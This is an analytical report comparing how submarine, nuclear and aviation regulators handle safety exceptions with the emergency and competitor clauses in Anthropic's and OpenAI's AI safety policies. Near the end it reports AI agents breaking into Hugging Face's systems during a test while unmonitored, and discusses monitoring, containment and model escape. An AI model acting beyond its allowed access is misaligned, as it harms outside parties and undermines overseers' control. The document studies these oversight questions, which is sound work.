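Headquarters staff in the submarine program attend training every year. They watch a video about Thresher, listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and are reminded that people were dying as it happened. The training also covers Challenger.

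The evidence is useful only if workers report their mistakes. At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine, managers do not punish honest mistakes, but they can discipline a worker for failing to report one. The shipyard holds about 140 formal reviews of non-nuclear problems a year, and its agreement with the union bars managers from using the results to discipline workers. Vanderbilt's nurses had much less reason to think they could safely report a mistake.

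### Who can waive a requirement

The Navy divides authority over SUBSAFE among three offices. Program managers build and maintain the submarines and are responsible for cost and schedule. A separate engineering office, the technical authority, controls the requirements. A safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE and audits compliance. Program managers can ask for a waiver but cannot grant themselves one.

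SUBSAFE does allow exceptions, under rules that depend on the boat and the requirement:

| Case | Rule |
|---|---|
| New boat, top-level requirement | The Navy does not normally accept a waiver |
| New boat, technical requirement | Rarely, for sound technical reasons, if the technical authority and the safety office both agree |
| Boat in service | The Navy may approve a "departure from specification" after careful technical analysis |
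| Defect within set limits | A shipyard or supervising office may decide, if the technical authority has formally delegated that power |

The Navy sometimes attaches conditions to a departure from specification for a boat in service. It might limit the boat's depth or speed until the fault is fixed, or require the repair when the boat returns to port. Such conditions give the crew a reason to want the exception to end, and limits on depth or speed give the boat more margin in the meantime.

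The power company could use the same idea. If its AI had incomplete evidence that a server belonged to an attacker, the duty officer could let the AI block traffic from the server but not shut the server down. The AI would get wider permission only when someone supplied the missing evidence.

The offices are not completely separate. In 2002, one admiral was responsible both for acquiring new submarines and for the directorate that contained the safety office, and he made the final decision to certify new boats. But the technical authority was outside his command, and both it and the safety office could halt certification until he resolved their concerns. The Navy had also delegated some waiver decisions to shipyards, partly because headquarters was shrinking.

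### The loss record

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. In SUBSAFE's first 40 years it lost one, compared with the roughly 13 it would have lost at the earlier rate. That submarine, USS Scorpion, sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard and had not received SUBSAFE certification.

Such a large fall is very unlikely to be luck, but SUBSAFE may not be the only cause. The Navy was also replacing its diesel boats with nuclear ones, and the earlier period included two world wars, which strained crews and shipyards.

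Leaving Scorpion out of the record also makes the program look a little better than it was. Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. Still, five years after Thresher, the Navy was sending uncertified boats to sea. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that the Navy limited these boats' depth and maneuvers until they were certified.

Orzalli, a retired admiral who had chaired the program's oversight committee, wrote that no certified submarine had been lost in SUBSAFE's first 50 years. If the risk was the same every year, it could still have been as high as 5.8 percent a year, or about one loss every 17 years, by the cautious bound used earlier for the shuttle. Even that would be a real improvement on one loss every three years.

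### The comparison with NASA

The Columbia board cited SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's ship reactors, as models. By 2003, those reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board found that SUBSAFE granted few waivers, while NASA waived its requirements more easily. It attributed much of the Navy's success to the same separation of powers it recommended for NASA.

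Naval Reactors also has practices that counteract the gradual loss of a standard. It records the reason for every technical requirement, so an engineer who wants to relax one can find out what it was for. Its director serves at least eight years. When nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers have to examine it critically themselves. Naval Reactors also teaches Vaughan's book on Challenger, and by 2003 it had trained more than 5,000 people on the accident, while NASA itself had no comparable course.

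However, Naval Reactors is not a clear example of separated powers. According to NASA, its project officers and technical directors report to the same director, and both are responsible for safety. It has a separate safety office, but expects everyone from the director to the most junior operator to take responsibility for the reactor. An organization may therefore be able to protect its requirements without copying SUBSAFE's three offices, if its leader consistently puts safety ahead of the schedule.

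The board's findings on SUBSAFE are also less independent than they look. They closely follow NASA's report, which the Navy's submarine team had reviewed for accuracy and, in many places, helped word. Sullivan told Congress that the exchange so far had consisted almost entirely of the Navy describing its practices to NASA.

NASA finished that report less than four weeks before Columbia's last launch. It described the shuttle program's controls on waivers as similar to the Navy's, since both required technical reasons, board review and formal approval. But it stated that NASA programs had "found it necessary to waive many program requirements that cannot be met." SUBSAFE's requirements, by contrast, were achievable. If nobody can meet a requirement, even a strict technical authority has to either grant waivers or stop the work.

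### Complacency and forged tests

SUBSAFE also drifted from its standards. In 1984, the Navy ordered an evaluation of the whole program, and in 1985 it made the safety and quality office an independent organization. The office's audits found discrepancies in the systems SUBSAFE covered, and several components failed. A group of senior experts reviewed the program from 1986 to 1988, and the Challenger disaster made their work more urgent. The audits and the review revealed complacency "fostered by past success", and people had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than hard requirements.

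The Navy had not lost a submarine since 1968, so its loss record did not reveal the problem. Audits found it before another submarine sank, which was a success for the program. But for its first 22 years, SUBSAFE lacked the independent office that the Columbia board later admired.

The audits missed falsified steel tests for much longer. Elaine Thomas was director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that cast steel for submarine hulls. In 2021, she admitted falsifying results to hide that steel had failed the Navy's requirements for strength and toughness, according to the Justice Department. The Day's *Metallurgist admits faking steel-test results for Navy subs* reports that she did this from 1985 through 2017 for at least 240 batches, about half of the steel the foundry produced for the Navy. Prosecutors did not allege that any hull had failed, but the Navy had to spend more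 because of the fraud.

Thomas hid failures in a test of whether the steel would crack in extreme cold, according to The Maritime Executive's *Metallurgist Sentenced to 2.5 Years for Faking Submarine Steel Tests*. Bradken, which had bought the foundry in 2008, paid $10.8 million to settle civil claims and entered a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department.

The fraud was deliberate concealment rather than normalization of deviance, and it shows a weakness in certifying from documents. An auditor who traced a casting back to its toughness test would have found a complete record with a false number. The fraud began in the year the Navy created its independent safety office, and was still going on during the senior review and when the Columbia board praised the program.

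Repeating some of the tests would have been a better defense. If half of a foundry's batches have false results, a second laboratory that retests five batches at random has a 97 percent chance of picking at least one false result. The power company should likewise ask someone outside the team that runs its AI to examine a few of the affected servers directly, because the AI's log could be complete and still wrong.

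### Submarines and competitive pressure

Military discipline cannot be the main reason for SUBSAFE's success, because the destroyers in Japan belonged to the same Navy. Under SUBSAFE, unlike in Japan, the people who rule on exceptions are engineers who do not have to provide ships for missions. The comparison is imperfect, since a crew's missed training is easier to overlook than a hole in the hull.

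The submarine program also has advantages that few companies share. The Navy bought only about five submarines a year before the Cold War ended, and production then fell to one every two years. These numbers were few enough that auditors could track individual valves. Only two shipyards build the boats, and for the Virginia class they cooperated instead of competing for the contract.

The shipyards still felt financial pressure. When orders collapsed in the early 1990s, one of them, Electric Boat, had to cut staff at every level to survive. But it could not win work by offering a less safe submarine sooner, because the Navy, its only customer, set the rules and would not accept an uncertified boat.

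A company with rivals can lose customers while its technical authority delays a product, and its chief executive can then overrule the authority or cut its budget. SUBSAFE offers little evidence on whether a veto would last under those conditions. The veto would probably be more likely to last if a regulator or the main customers imposed the same requirement on every competitor, as the Navy does with its two shipyards.

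Rocket launches allow a rough comparison with a commercial industry. The Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded nonprofit, independently checks launch readiness for the US Air Force. The Columbia board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches with these checks, against 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. The checks may not explain the whole difference, because the commercial sector may have flown newer rockets and the Air Force could delay launches.

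Other parts of SUBSAFE should transfer more easily. Without waiting for its competitors, a company can define a narrow set of critical functions, refuse to proceed when evidence is missing, and set limits on every exception. These measures still take time, but much less than applying submarine standards to everything the company does.

Rapid technical change would be harder to handle, because SUBSAFE's rules are based on experience with generations of similar boats. The Navy faced a version of this problem with the Virginia class, the first submarines to rely mainly on computers for steering and diving. Navy engineers wrote ten new rules for controlling the boat's critical functions and studied how the aviation industry certified software. According to NASA, the overarching rule was that software must not be able to take control of the submarine from the crew.

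## Emergency departures from the rules in nuclear plants and aircraft

The submarine program decides most exceptions before a boat sails, while engineers have time to examine the evidence. A reactor operator losing cooling water or an aircraft captain with smoke in the cabin has only minutes. US regulations let both break a rule on their own judgment and account for it afterwards, so these regulations are the closest precedents for an emergency clause in AI safety rules.

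### The emergency clause for reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor in the United States. Each license includes technical specifications, which limit how the plant may run. For example, they might allow a plant to run for seven days with a certain standby component out of service, and then require it to shut down within eight hours.

Plants used to be wary of breaking these limits even in an emergency. The NRC (1982) cited that reluctance when it proposed a clause to make clear that they could. It issued the clause in 1983 as section 50.54(x) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), with a companion paragraph, (y), on who must approve. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Together with the NRC's reporting rules, the two paragraphs set six conditions:

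1. There is an emergency.
2. The action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety.
3. No action within the license that would protect people adequately, or equally well, is immediately apparent.
4. A licensed senior operator, at minimum, approves the action before anyone takes it.
5. The plant notifies the NRC as soon as practical, and always within an hour.
6. The plant sends the NRC a written report within 60 days.

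The second condition bars an operator from using the clause for tempting purposes such as continuing to sell electricity or saving an expensive turbine. The NRC does let an operator use it to protect the plant's own workers.

Under the third condition, the operator has to prove only that no lawful alternative was obvious at the time, not that none existed. If an investigator finds one after a week of study, the operator has not necessarily broken the rule. That seems fair to someone who had ten minutes to act, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the operator honestly missed an alternative or ignored it for convenience.

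People in the industry have argued over the fourth condition. In 2004, the NRC approved an industry template for security plans under which a plant's top official needed a senior operator's agreement to depart from the license. Some asked whether the regulation required this. In *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a proposed clarification, the NRC answered that it did not. A senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure, and the decision passes to more senior managers if they are available. They need neither an operator's license nor an operator's agreement.

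This reading weakens the condition, because a senior operator has passed the NRC's examinations on that reactor, while a manager may know it less well and usually has to worry about the plant's costs. A plant may still require both to agree, which looks like the better rule whenever both are present.

The one-hour deadline, set in a separate section of the eCFR, means the NRC often hears about a departure while the emergency is still happening. The written report comes later because it has a different purpose. According to an NRC training manual, such reports help plants apply lessons from experience to their operations.

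The clause sets no time limit on a departure. The departure has to end when it is no longer "immediately needed", and the people who started it are the first to judge when that is.

A separate paragraph covers national security emergencies. Only an act of Congress or a presidential order can establish one, and the plant must receive the objectives from the national command authority through the NRC. An operator can see that a reactor is overheating but cannot judge a threat to the nation, so it makes sense to give the two decisions to different people.

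### How often plants have used it

The NRC does not appear to publish a count of emergency departures, though someone could compile one from the notice and report that each departure should have produced. Without a count, the belief that plants rarely use the clause is based on the absence of known abuse, which is weaker evidence than a low count would be.

NRC documents describe suspending security measures as one use of emergency exceptions. *Entergy Nuclear Operations, Inc.; FitzPatrick Nuclear Power Plant* states that the security rules have long accounted for the possibility that a plant might need to do this, for example in severe weather. A plant might call guards in from exposed posts as a hurricane approaches. The security regulations now treat severe weather separately from other emergencies. In either case, a licensed senior operator must approve the suspension, and one of the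 two provisions also requires input from a security supervisor (Federal Register, 2014).

Storms are frequent enough on some coasts that nuclear plants could have come to invoke the general clause routinely. A separate provision avoids this by letting guards take shelter without anyone stretching the meaning of a danger to the public.

The NRC seems content with the clause, since it has copied the wording into its newer Part 53 reactor rules. The reporting duty could change, however. Hale (2026) reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that, in September 2026, the agency proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations, including its requirements for reporting nonemergency events. Oddly, those requirements include the one-hour notice.

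### Enforcement discretion

Most reasons for breaking a license are not emergencies. Suppose a pump fails, the license gives the plant seven days to fix it or shut down, and the replacement part will arrive on the eighth. Shutting down a reactor subjects its equipment to changes in temperature and pressure that carry some risk, and the pump would be working again a day later.

The plant can then ask the NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion. According to the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, these notices cover unanticipated, temporary breaches when compliance would force a shutdown or power reduction without a matching safety benefit. The NRC openly accepts that the plant will violate its license and chooses not to enforce the part being violated. In severe weather, the agency can also consider how losing the plant's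 electricity would harm the public.

Plant operators who use the emergency clause act first and notify the NRC within an hour. To get enforcement discretion, they need prior approval from NRC staff, who are independent of the plant.

NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists the notices since 2000. These are the totals without refusals:

| Period | Notices to plants | Average per year |
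|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | 61 | 15 |
| 2004–2013 | 34 | 3.4 |
| 2014 | 11 | 11 |
| 2015–2025 | 24 | 2.2 |

The country has had roughly 100 reactors for most of this time, so a typical reactor would have received a notice about every seven years at the early rate and about every 32 years at the rate since 2004. This is a rare case of an exception that became less common over two decades, and the public can check the figures.

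The table's totals exclude 54 notices that the NRC issued to named individuals at the Dresden plant in Illinois in July 2002. Including them would make that year look misleadingly bad.

The fall after 2003 also has more than one possible explanation. Plants may have had fewer problems, the NRC may have become stricter, or it may have amended licenses to allow longer repairs, so that plants needed discretion less often. A license change had a similar effect on a small scale at Turkey Point in Florida in 2014, when the plant's cooling canals became too warm. The NRC issued a notice of discretion in July, extended it eight days later, and in August raised the license's temperature limit from 100°F to 104°F. After that, water at 103°F no longer needed an exception. The NRC changed the rule openly, but a count of exceptions would not show whether the canals had cooled or the NRC had raised the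 limit.

Wolf Creek, a single-reactor plant in Kansas, was well above the national average, with eight of the 69 notices issued since 2004. The NRC granted it two in the first half of 2013 and refused a third that October. It is unclear from the list why Wolf Creek asked so often, and the plant may simply have had bad luck with its equipment. Still, anyone who publishes a count of exceptions should break it down by user, because one user could come to rely on them routinely while the total stays low.

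The list contained 130 granted notices and only two refusals. This may make the process look more lenient than it was, since plants may not formally request notices they expect to be refused.

In 1994, the NRC noticed that its staff were applying the policy inconsistently. A staff team and the agency's inspector general reviewed the policy and found that staff had generally followed procedure and made technically sound decisions, according to NRC's *Issue 180*. The NRC kept the policy and issued clearer guidance in November 1995. Notices still averaged 15 a year from 2000 to 2003, so the guidance is unlikely to explain the later fall.

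The current NRC enforcement manual also bars plants under special oversight for poor performance from using this exception, which gives plant managers a reason to protect their record.

### Davis-Besse

The worst scare in US nuclear power since Three Mile Island followed the extension of an inspection deadline at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The case involved neither the emergency clause nor a notice of enforcement discretion.

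The rods that control a reactor pass through metal nozzles in its lid, a steel cap about six inches thick. By 2001, inspectors had found cracks in the nozzles at several plants. A crack running around a nozzle could let the pressure inside the reactor eject the nozzle, leaving a hole. That August, the NRC asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait.

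FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. According to the campaign group NIRS, cracks had already been found at every other US plant like Davis-Besse. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by December 31. According to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* (2002), the company argued that an early shutdown would be costly and could cause power shortages. The two sides agreed on a February 16 shutdown, 47 days after the date in the draft order.

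The plant shut down that day as agreed. In March, workers found a cavity about the size of a football in the lid. Acid in the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through the steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure. GAO (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial reactor since 1979.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that officials had "strong justification" to order an early shutdown. The inspector general blamed the delay largely on concern for FirstEnergy's finances, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*.

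The agency's chairman objected strongly. The NRC replied that December 31 had never been a fixed deadline, because its request had told plants how to justify a later date. It also argued that the inspection had confirmed the staff's judgment that the risk of a cracked nozzle being ejected between December 31 and February 16 was acceptably small. The NRC (2003) complained that the inspector general had not mentioned this.

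The NRC's reply is partly fair. The corrosion had taken years, so another 47 days probably made the cavity little bigger. But the plant ran for those 47 days on the basis of a staff estimate of the risk from cracks, which left out the greater danger, the missing steel. The lack of an accident in those weeks is no more reassuring than the safe return of a shuttle with damaged O-rings.

One warning sign came in 2000, when the plant showed the NRC's resident inspector a photograph of rust and acid deposits on the lid. GAO's report, which includes the photograph, found that the process for allowing the delay lacked credibility. It recommended guidance on when to shut a plant down, but the NRC disagreed with that recommendation.

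FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information while arguing for the later date, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million. The NRC was a separate organization with the legal power to refuse, much like the independent authority the Columbia board wanted for NASA, but it relied on the applicant for facts about the lid, and the applicant had a lot of money at stake. The NRC could have required someone it trusted to inspect the lid before granting any extension, although that would have required the shutdown FirstEnergy wanted to postpone.

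### The captain's emergency authority

Pilots have even more discretion in an emergency than nuclear plant staff do. Section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR) makes the pilot in command the final authority on the operation of an aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from any of the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks, the pilot must send it a written report.

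A captain with a fire on board may fly faster than the speed limit, ignore an air traffic controller's instruction, or land on a closed runway. The captain doesn't need approval first, because asking for it would take time and nobody on the ground knows more about what is happening in the aircraft.

The words "to the extent required" permit only the deviations needed to deal with the emergency. A fire may justify landing at the nearest airport without clearance, but it does not excuse an unrelated violation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals against FAA penalties, has also refused to excuse pilots whose poor planning created the emergency. A pilot who takes off with too little fuel may break a rule to land safely and still face a penalty.

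This usefully adds to the reactor clause. It leaves the pilot free to act in the air but gives no one a reason to plan on having an emergency. An airline that regularly cut its fuel reserves could not rely on its captains' emergency authority to make up for the shortfall.

Airline captains have a stricter reporting duty than private pilots. Under section 121.557, they must keep air traffic control and the airline's dispatchers informed during the emergency. They must also report any departure from the rules in writing, through the airline, within ten days of returning to their home base. A private pilot must report only if the FAA asks, and the FAA may never learn what happened if the pilot was not talking to a controller. No one can reliably tell how many private pilots have excused a shortcut by telling themselves it was an emergency.

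With airliners, the better-documented problem is that crews hesitate to declare an emergency. In January 1990, an Avianca Boeing 707 bound for New York spent more than an hour in holding patterns because of bad weather. The crew told controllers they were running out of fuel and asked for priority, but never declared an emergency. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people.

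The NRC had worried about the same reluctance when it wrote its clause. If an organization makes an emergency power embarrassing or laborious to use, staff may rarely use it, even when it would save lives, so a low count is not always a good sign.

### Flying with broken equipment

Airliners have thousands of parts, and on any given day some do not work. If every fault grounded the aircraft, airlines would be under great pressure to ignore faults. The minimum equipment list lets them fly legally with some faults by specifying which items may be broken and under what conditions.

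The FAA approves a master list, for each type of aircraft, of equipment that may be out of service during flight. Each airline writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser. Equipment that is essential to safe flight in all conditions, such as the rudder, cannot go on the list. For listed items, the airline may have to disable the part, label it, or change how the crew flies. For example, a Boeing 737 with one of its two air-conditioning units out generally has to stay at or below 25,000 feet. The Navy similarly limits the depth of a submarine with a known fault.

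Each item also has a repair deadline, not counting the day on which someone records the fault:

| Category | Repair deadline | Extension by the airline |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set individually for each item | None |
| B | 3 days | Once, by up to 3 days |
| C | 10 days | Once, by up to 10 days |
| D | 120 days | None |

An airline needs the FAA's authorization to use these extensions and must tell the agency within 24 hours each time it grants itself one. A category C fault can therefore stay on an aircraft for at most 20 days before the airline has to repair it, ground the aircraft or go to the FAA. The Navy's mitigation plans had no such limit, and neither did the emergency pesticide permits that governments renewed every spring.

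Unlike an ordinary expiry date, the deadline applies to the fault rather than to the permission. An airline has to fix the part and cannot meet the deadline by filing a new form. Once the part is fixed, the exception is no longer needed.

An airline could try to get around the table's time limits by signing off a weak repair and getting a new deadline when the fault returns. Regulators expect airlines to track repeated faults, but the limits alone do not prevent this practice.

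The minimum equipment list also depends on someone understanding what the fault means. On August 20, 2008, mechanics in Madrid inspected a Spanair MD-82 whose air-temperature probe was heating up on the ground, though it should heat only in flight. The list allowed the aircraft to fly with the probe's heater off, so they disabled the heater. The pilots then forgot to extend the flaps for takeoff, and the warning that should have alerted them did not sound. The crash killed 154 people.

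The heater and the warning depended on the same relay to sense whether the aircraft was on the ground. The same fault may therefore have overheated the probe and disabled the warning, although Spanish investigators could not establish this for certain. The mechanics had followed the list, but its instructions were for a faulty heater. The warning's failure was the kind of unnoticed loss of a defense that Rasmussen described.

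### Why the emergency clauses stayed narrow

Neither the reactor clause nor the captain's authority is known to have come into routine use. One likely reason is that the person who breaks the rule shares the danger. A captain who lands on a closed runway is on the aircraft, and a reactor operator works a short walk from the reactor, so both have good reason not to take a risk just to save time.

Shared danger is not enough to make people careful, however, because they must first recognize it. The captains of the Navy's uncertified destroyers sailed with their crews, and the staff at Davis-Besse worked beside the corroding reactor lid for years. Shared danger also offers less protection when a manager who may be nowhere near the reactor makes the decision, as the NRC's reading of its rule allows.

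These emergencies also have a visible end, which helps. Once the aircraft lands or the operators stabilize the reactor, the reason for breaking the rule is gone. A regulator dealing with a pest that returns every spring has no such clear endpoint. In some long emergencies, an outside decision can provide one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the NRC offered plants temporary exemptions from its limits on working hours, on request and for a defined period. It also offered exemptions from its licensing requirements for operators, and stopped considering new ones when the federal public health emergency ended in May 2023. The government chose that date without considering whether any particular plant still found the exemptions useful.

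Scrutiny probably matters too, since a plant manager who invokes the clause has to phone the regulator within the hour. But the Navy's mitigation plans also went to headquarters, and they accomplished little because nobody there was willing to keep a ship in port. Having to report restrains people only if the recipient might object, as the NRC can by penalizing a plant and the FAA can by taking away a pilot's license.

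The most persuasive explanation is that people who want to break a rule for convenience have options other than claiming an emergency. A plant with a late spare part can ask for enforcement discretion, and an airline with a broken air-conditioning unit can use its minimum equipment list. At Vanderbilt, by contrast, once the ordinary route became too slow, nurses who needed a bag of fluids had only the emergency override.

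Davis-Besse, which involved an extended deadline, and the Spanair flight, which left under an ordinary maintenance allowance, both fit this explanation. These separate channels kept production pressure away from the emergency clauses but did not remove it, so they needed deadlines and outside inspection of their own.

No regulator has tested these arrangements by trying a reactor clause without the one-hour notice, or by grounding every aircraft with a listed fault to see whether captains began to claim false emergencies. Nuclear emergencies are also rare, so the clause's use has had few chances to spread. An organization that defends against cyberattacks might face a real emergency every week, which would give use of the same wording far more chances to spread.

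## Emergency and competitor clauses in AI companies' safety policies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote the clause that lets a nuclear plant depart from its license in an emergency, and the plant must notify the agency within an hour. AI companies mostly write their own restrictions, judge for themselves whether a model has triggered one, and revise any that no longer seem to fit. A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, adopted one in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December. Both companies have at some point reserved the right to relax their safeguards in response to what others were doing with AI.

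### Anthropic's clause for an extreme emergency

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A more dangerous model needed better protection against theft and harder tests before release. Anthropic promised to pause if it became able to build a model before it could put the safeguards for that model's level in place, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

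The policy had one large exception. In an "extreme emergency", Anthropic (2023) "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". The text contains five conditions:

1. A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, is scaling up AI recklessly.
2. This is likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe unless someone stops it.
3. AI is itself helpful in the defense.
4. Anthropic consults government authorities.
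5. Anthropic publicly presents a compelling case, to the extent possible.

Together, these conditions are much stricter than the reactor clause, and no one could honestly claim that a weekly event met them. But the first three conditions come after the words "such as", so they describe an example of an emergency rather than define one. Anthropic had to consult governments but did not need their consent. The clause also set no time limit and did not specify which restrictions the company could loosen.

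Anthropic put the clause under its rules for updating the policy, which required the board's approval. Using it would therefore have been closer to a hurried revision of the policy than to an emergency departure from it. When a reactor operator breaks a rule in an emergency, the rule stays in force, and the operator follows it again once the reactor is stable. Anthropic would have loosened the rule itself, and someone would later have had to decide to tighten it.

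There is no public sign that Anthropic ever used the clause. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's first two and a half years, it mentioned no emergency loosening. A secret use is conceivable, because Anthropic had promised to make a public case only to the extent possible.

In Anthropic's 2023 policy, a safety level measured how much danger a model added to a baseline, and a footnote excluded other advanced AI systems from that baseline. A model could drop to a lower level if the world's defenses improved, but not because a competitor's model already gave the same dangerous help. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

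### How competitors entered Anthropic's policy

Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and this put the world at serious risk. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The exception no longer required a rogue state, an imminent catastrophe, or AI that would be useful in stopping anyone, so a careless rival company could trigger it.

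Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy.

The first was that nobody could tell for certain when a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

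The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would prompt governments and other companies to act, but governments had moved slowly and come to put competitiveness and growth first.

The third was that one company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most dangerous models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND on protecting models from theft. RAND had described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

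Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Anthropic will grade itself on the goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

Version 3.4, from July 2026, contains commitments that depend on what competitors do. In less than three years, Anthropic had gone from refusing to take rivals' conduct into account, to treating it as grounds for an exception, to making it part of the policy's ordinary terms. A similar rule at the power company would let its AI leave the network whenever other utilities' AIs were doing so. Nobody at the company could easily check whether they were, and the other utilities might have the same rule.

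### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a competitor clause with four conditions. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for a type of dangerous capability only if it does the following:

1. It rigorously confirms that another developer has released a system with that capability without comparable safeguards.
2. It judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
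3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim.

The fourth condition is a good one because a company that follows it can never be the least careful developer, and has to improve if the careless rival does. The clause therefore can't start a race to the bottom, although it does let the least careful developer lower the minimum for everyone else.

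The second condition depends on the kind of harm. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, a second model that gives the same help may add little danger. But a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues something its developers did not intend, adds a risk of its own. Suppose five companies each run an independent 1 percent risk per year that their own model causes a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9 percent. A rival's carelessness does not make an escape from OpenAI's computers less harmful, so the clause, which OpenAI wrote to cover both kinds of harm, should probably not apply to misalignment at all.

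The framework also lets OpenAI consider competitors' conduct in ordinary release decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough for each release. One of the four things it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models, including public evidence of how well those companies safeguard them. OpenAI can therefore give weight to a rival's weak safeguards without invoking the competitor clause or making the announcement it requires. A count of how often OpenAI invoked the clause would not include these decisions, just as NASA's waiver count did not include the gaps listed in the fuel tank project's separate document.

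OpenAI slowed down with its 2026 model Astra and gave safety reasons for doing so. It did not cite the competitor clause in its three main posts about the model.

### What the framework required at the "Critical" level

OpenAI's framework sets two capability thresholds. A "High" model could significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

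For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in April 2025. It had no Critical models then and expected to update the framework before it had one.

This resembles the launch constraint that Mulloy imposed on the shuttle's boosters, because the organization under the restriction also decides what will satisfy it. OpenAI's safeguards for High models were already hard to interpret. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, called the High standard "super vague" and objected that it was unclear how much assurance would be enough.

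The submarine program avoids this problem by specifying the required evidence in advance, such as a weld's test record, which either exists or doesn't. AI developers have no test as settled as a weld test, so some vagueness is unavoidable, but it leaves outsiders with no fixed standard for measuring drift.

### Astra and the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Test results for Astra, which was not involved in the breach, soon gave OpenAI a second reason to slow down.

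| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical; paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
| August 18 | Said it would change its framework; kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run |
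| September 1 | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| Late September | Paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
| October 23 | Described its new containment and the restart of training |

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on August 7, the day after it reached its conclusion about Astra. The company continued only the work on the model that met the stricter controls. The framework arguably allowed this, because OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical.

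OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that after the breach, the company isolated research computers more strictly from the internet and extended monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models used tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

One of OpenAI's new rules is worth copying. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an alert. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Doubt is therefore enough reason to pause, whereas engineers at NASA in 1986 and 2003 had to prove that something was dangerous.

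The monitoring could still weaken in either of the ways earlier safeguards did. If nearly all of the alerts turn out to be false, staff may start clearing them by habit, as nurses did with heart monitor alarms. And a 20 percent surcharge gives every research team a reason to argue that its own work doesn't need monitoring.

In the same post, OpenAI said its framework would have to change. Most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update it before any model became Critical. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the September 1 post, applied the 2025 definition of Critical unchanged and cited no new version of the framework.

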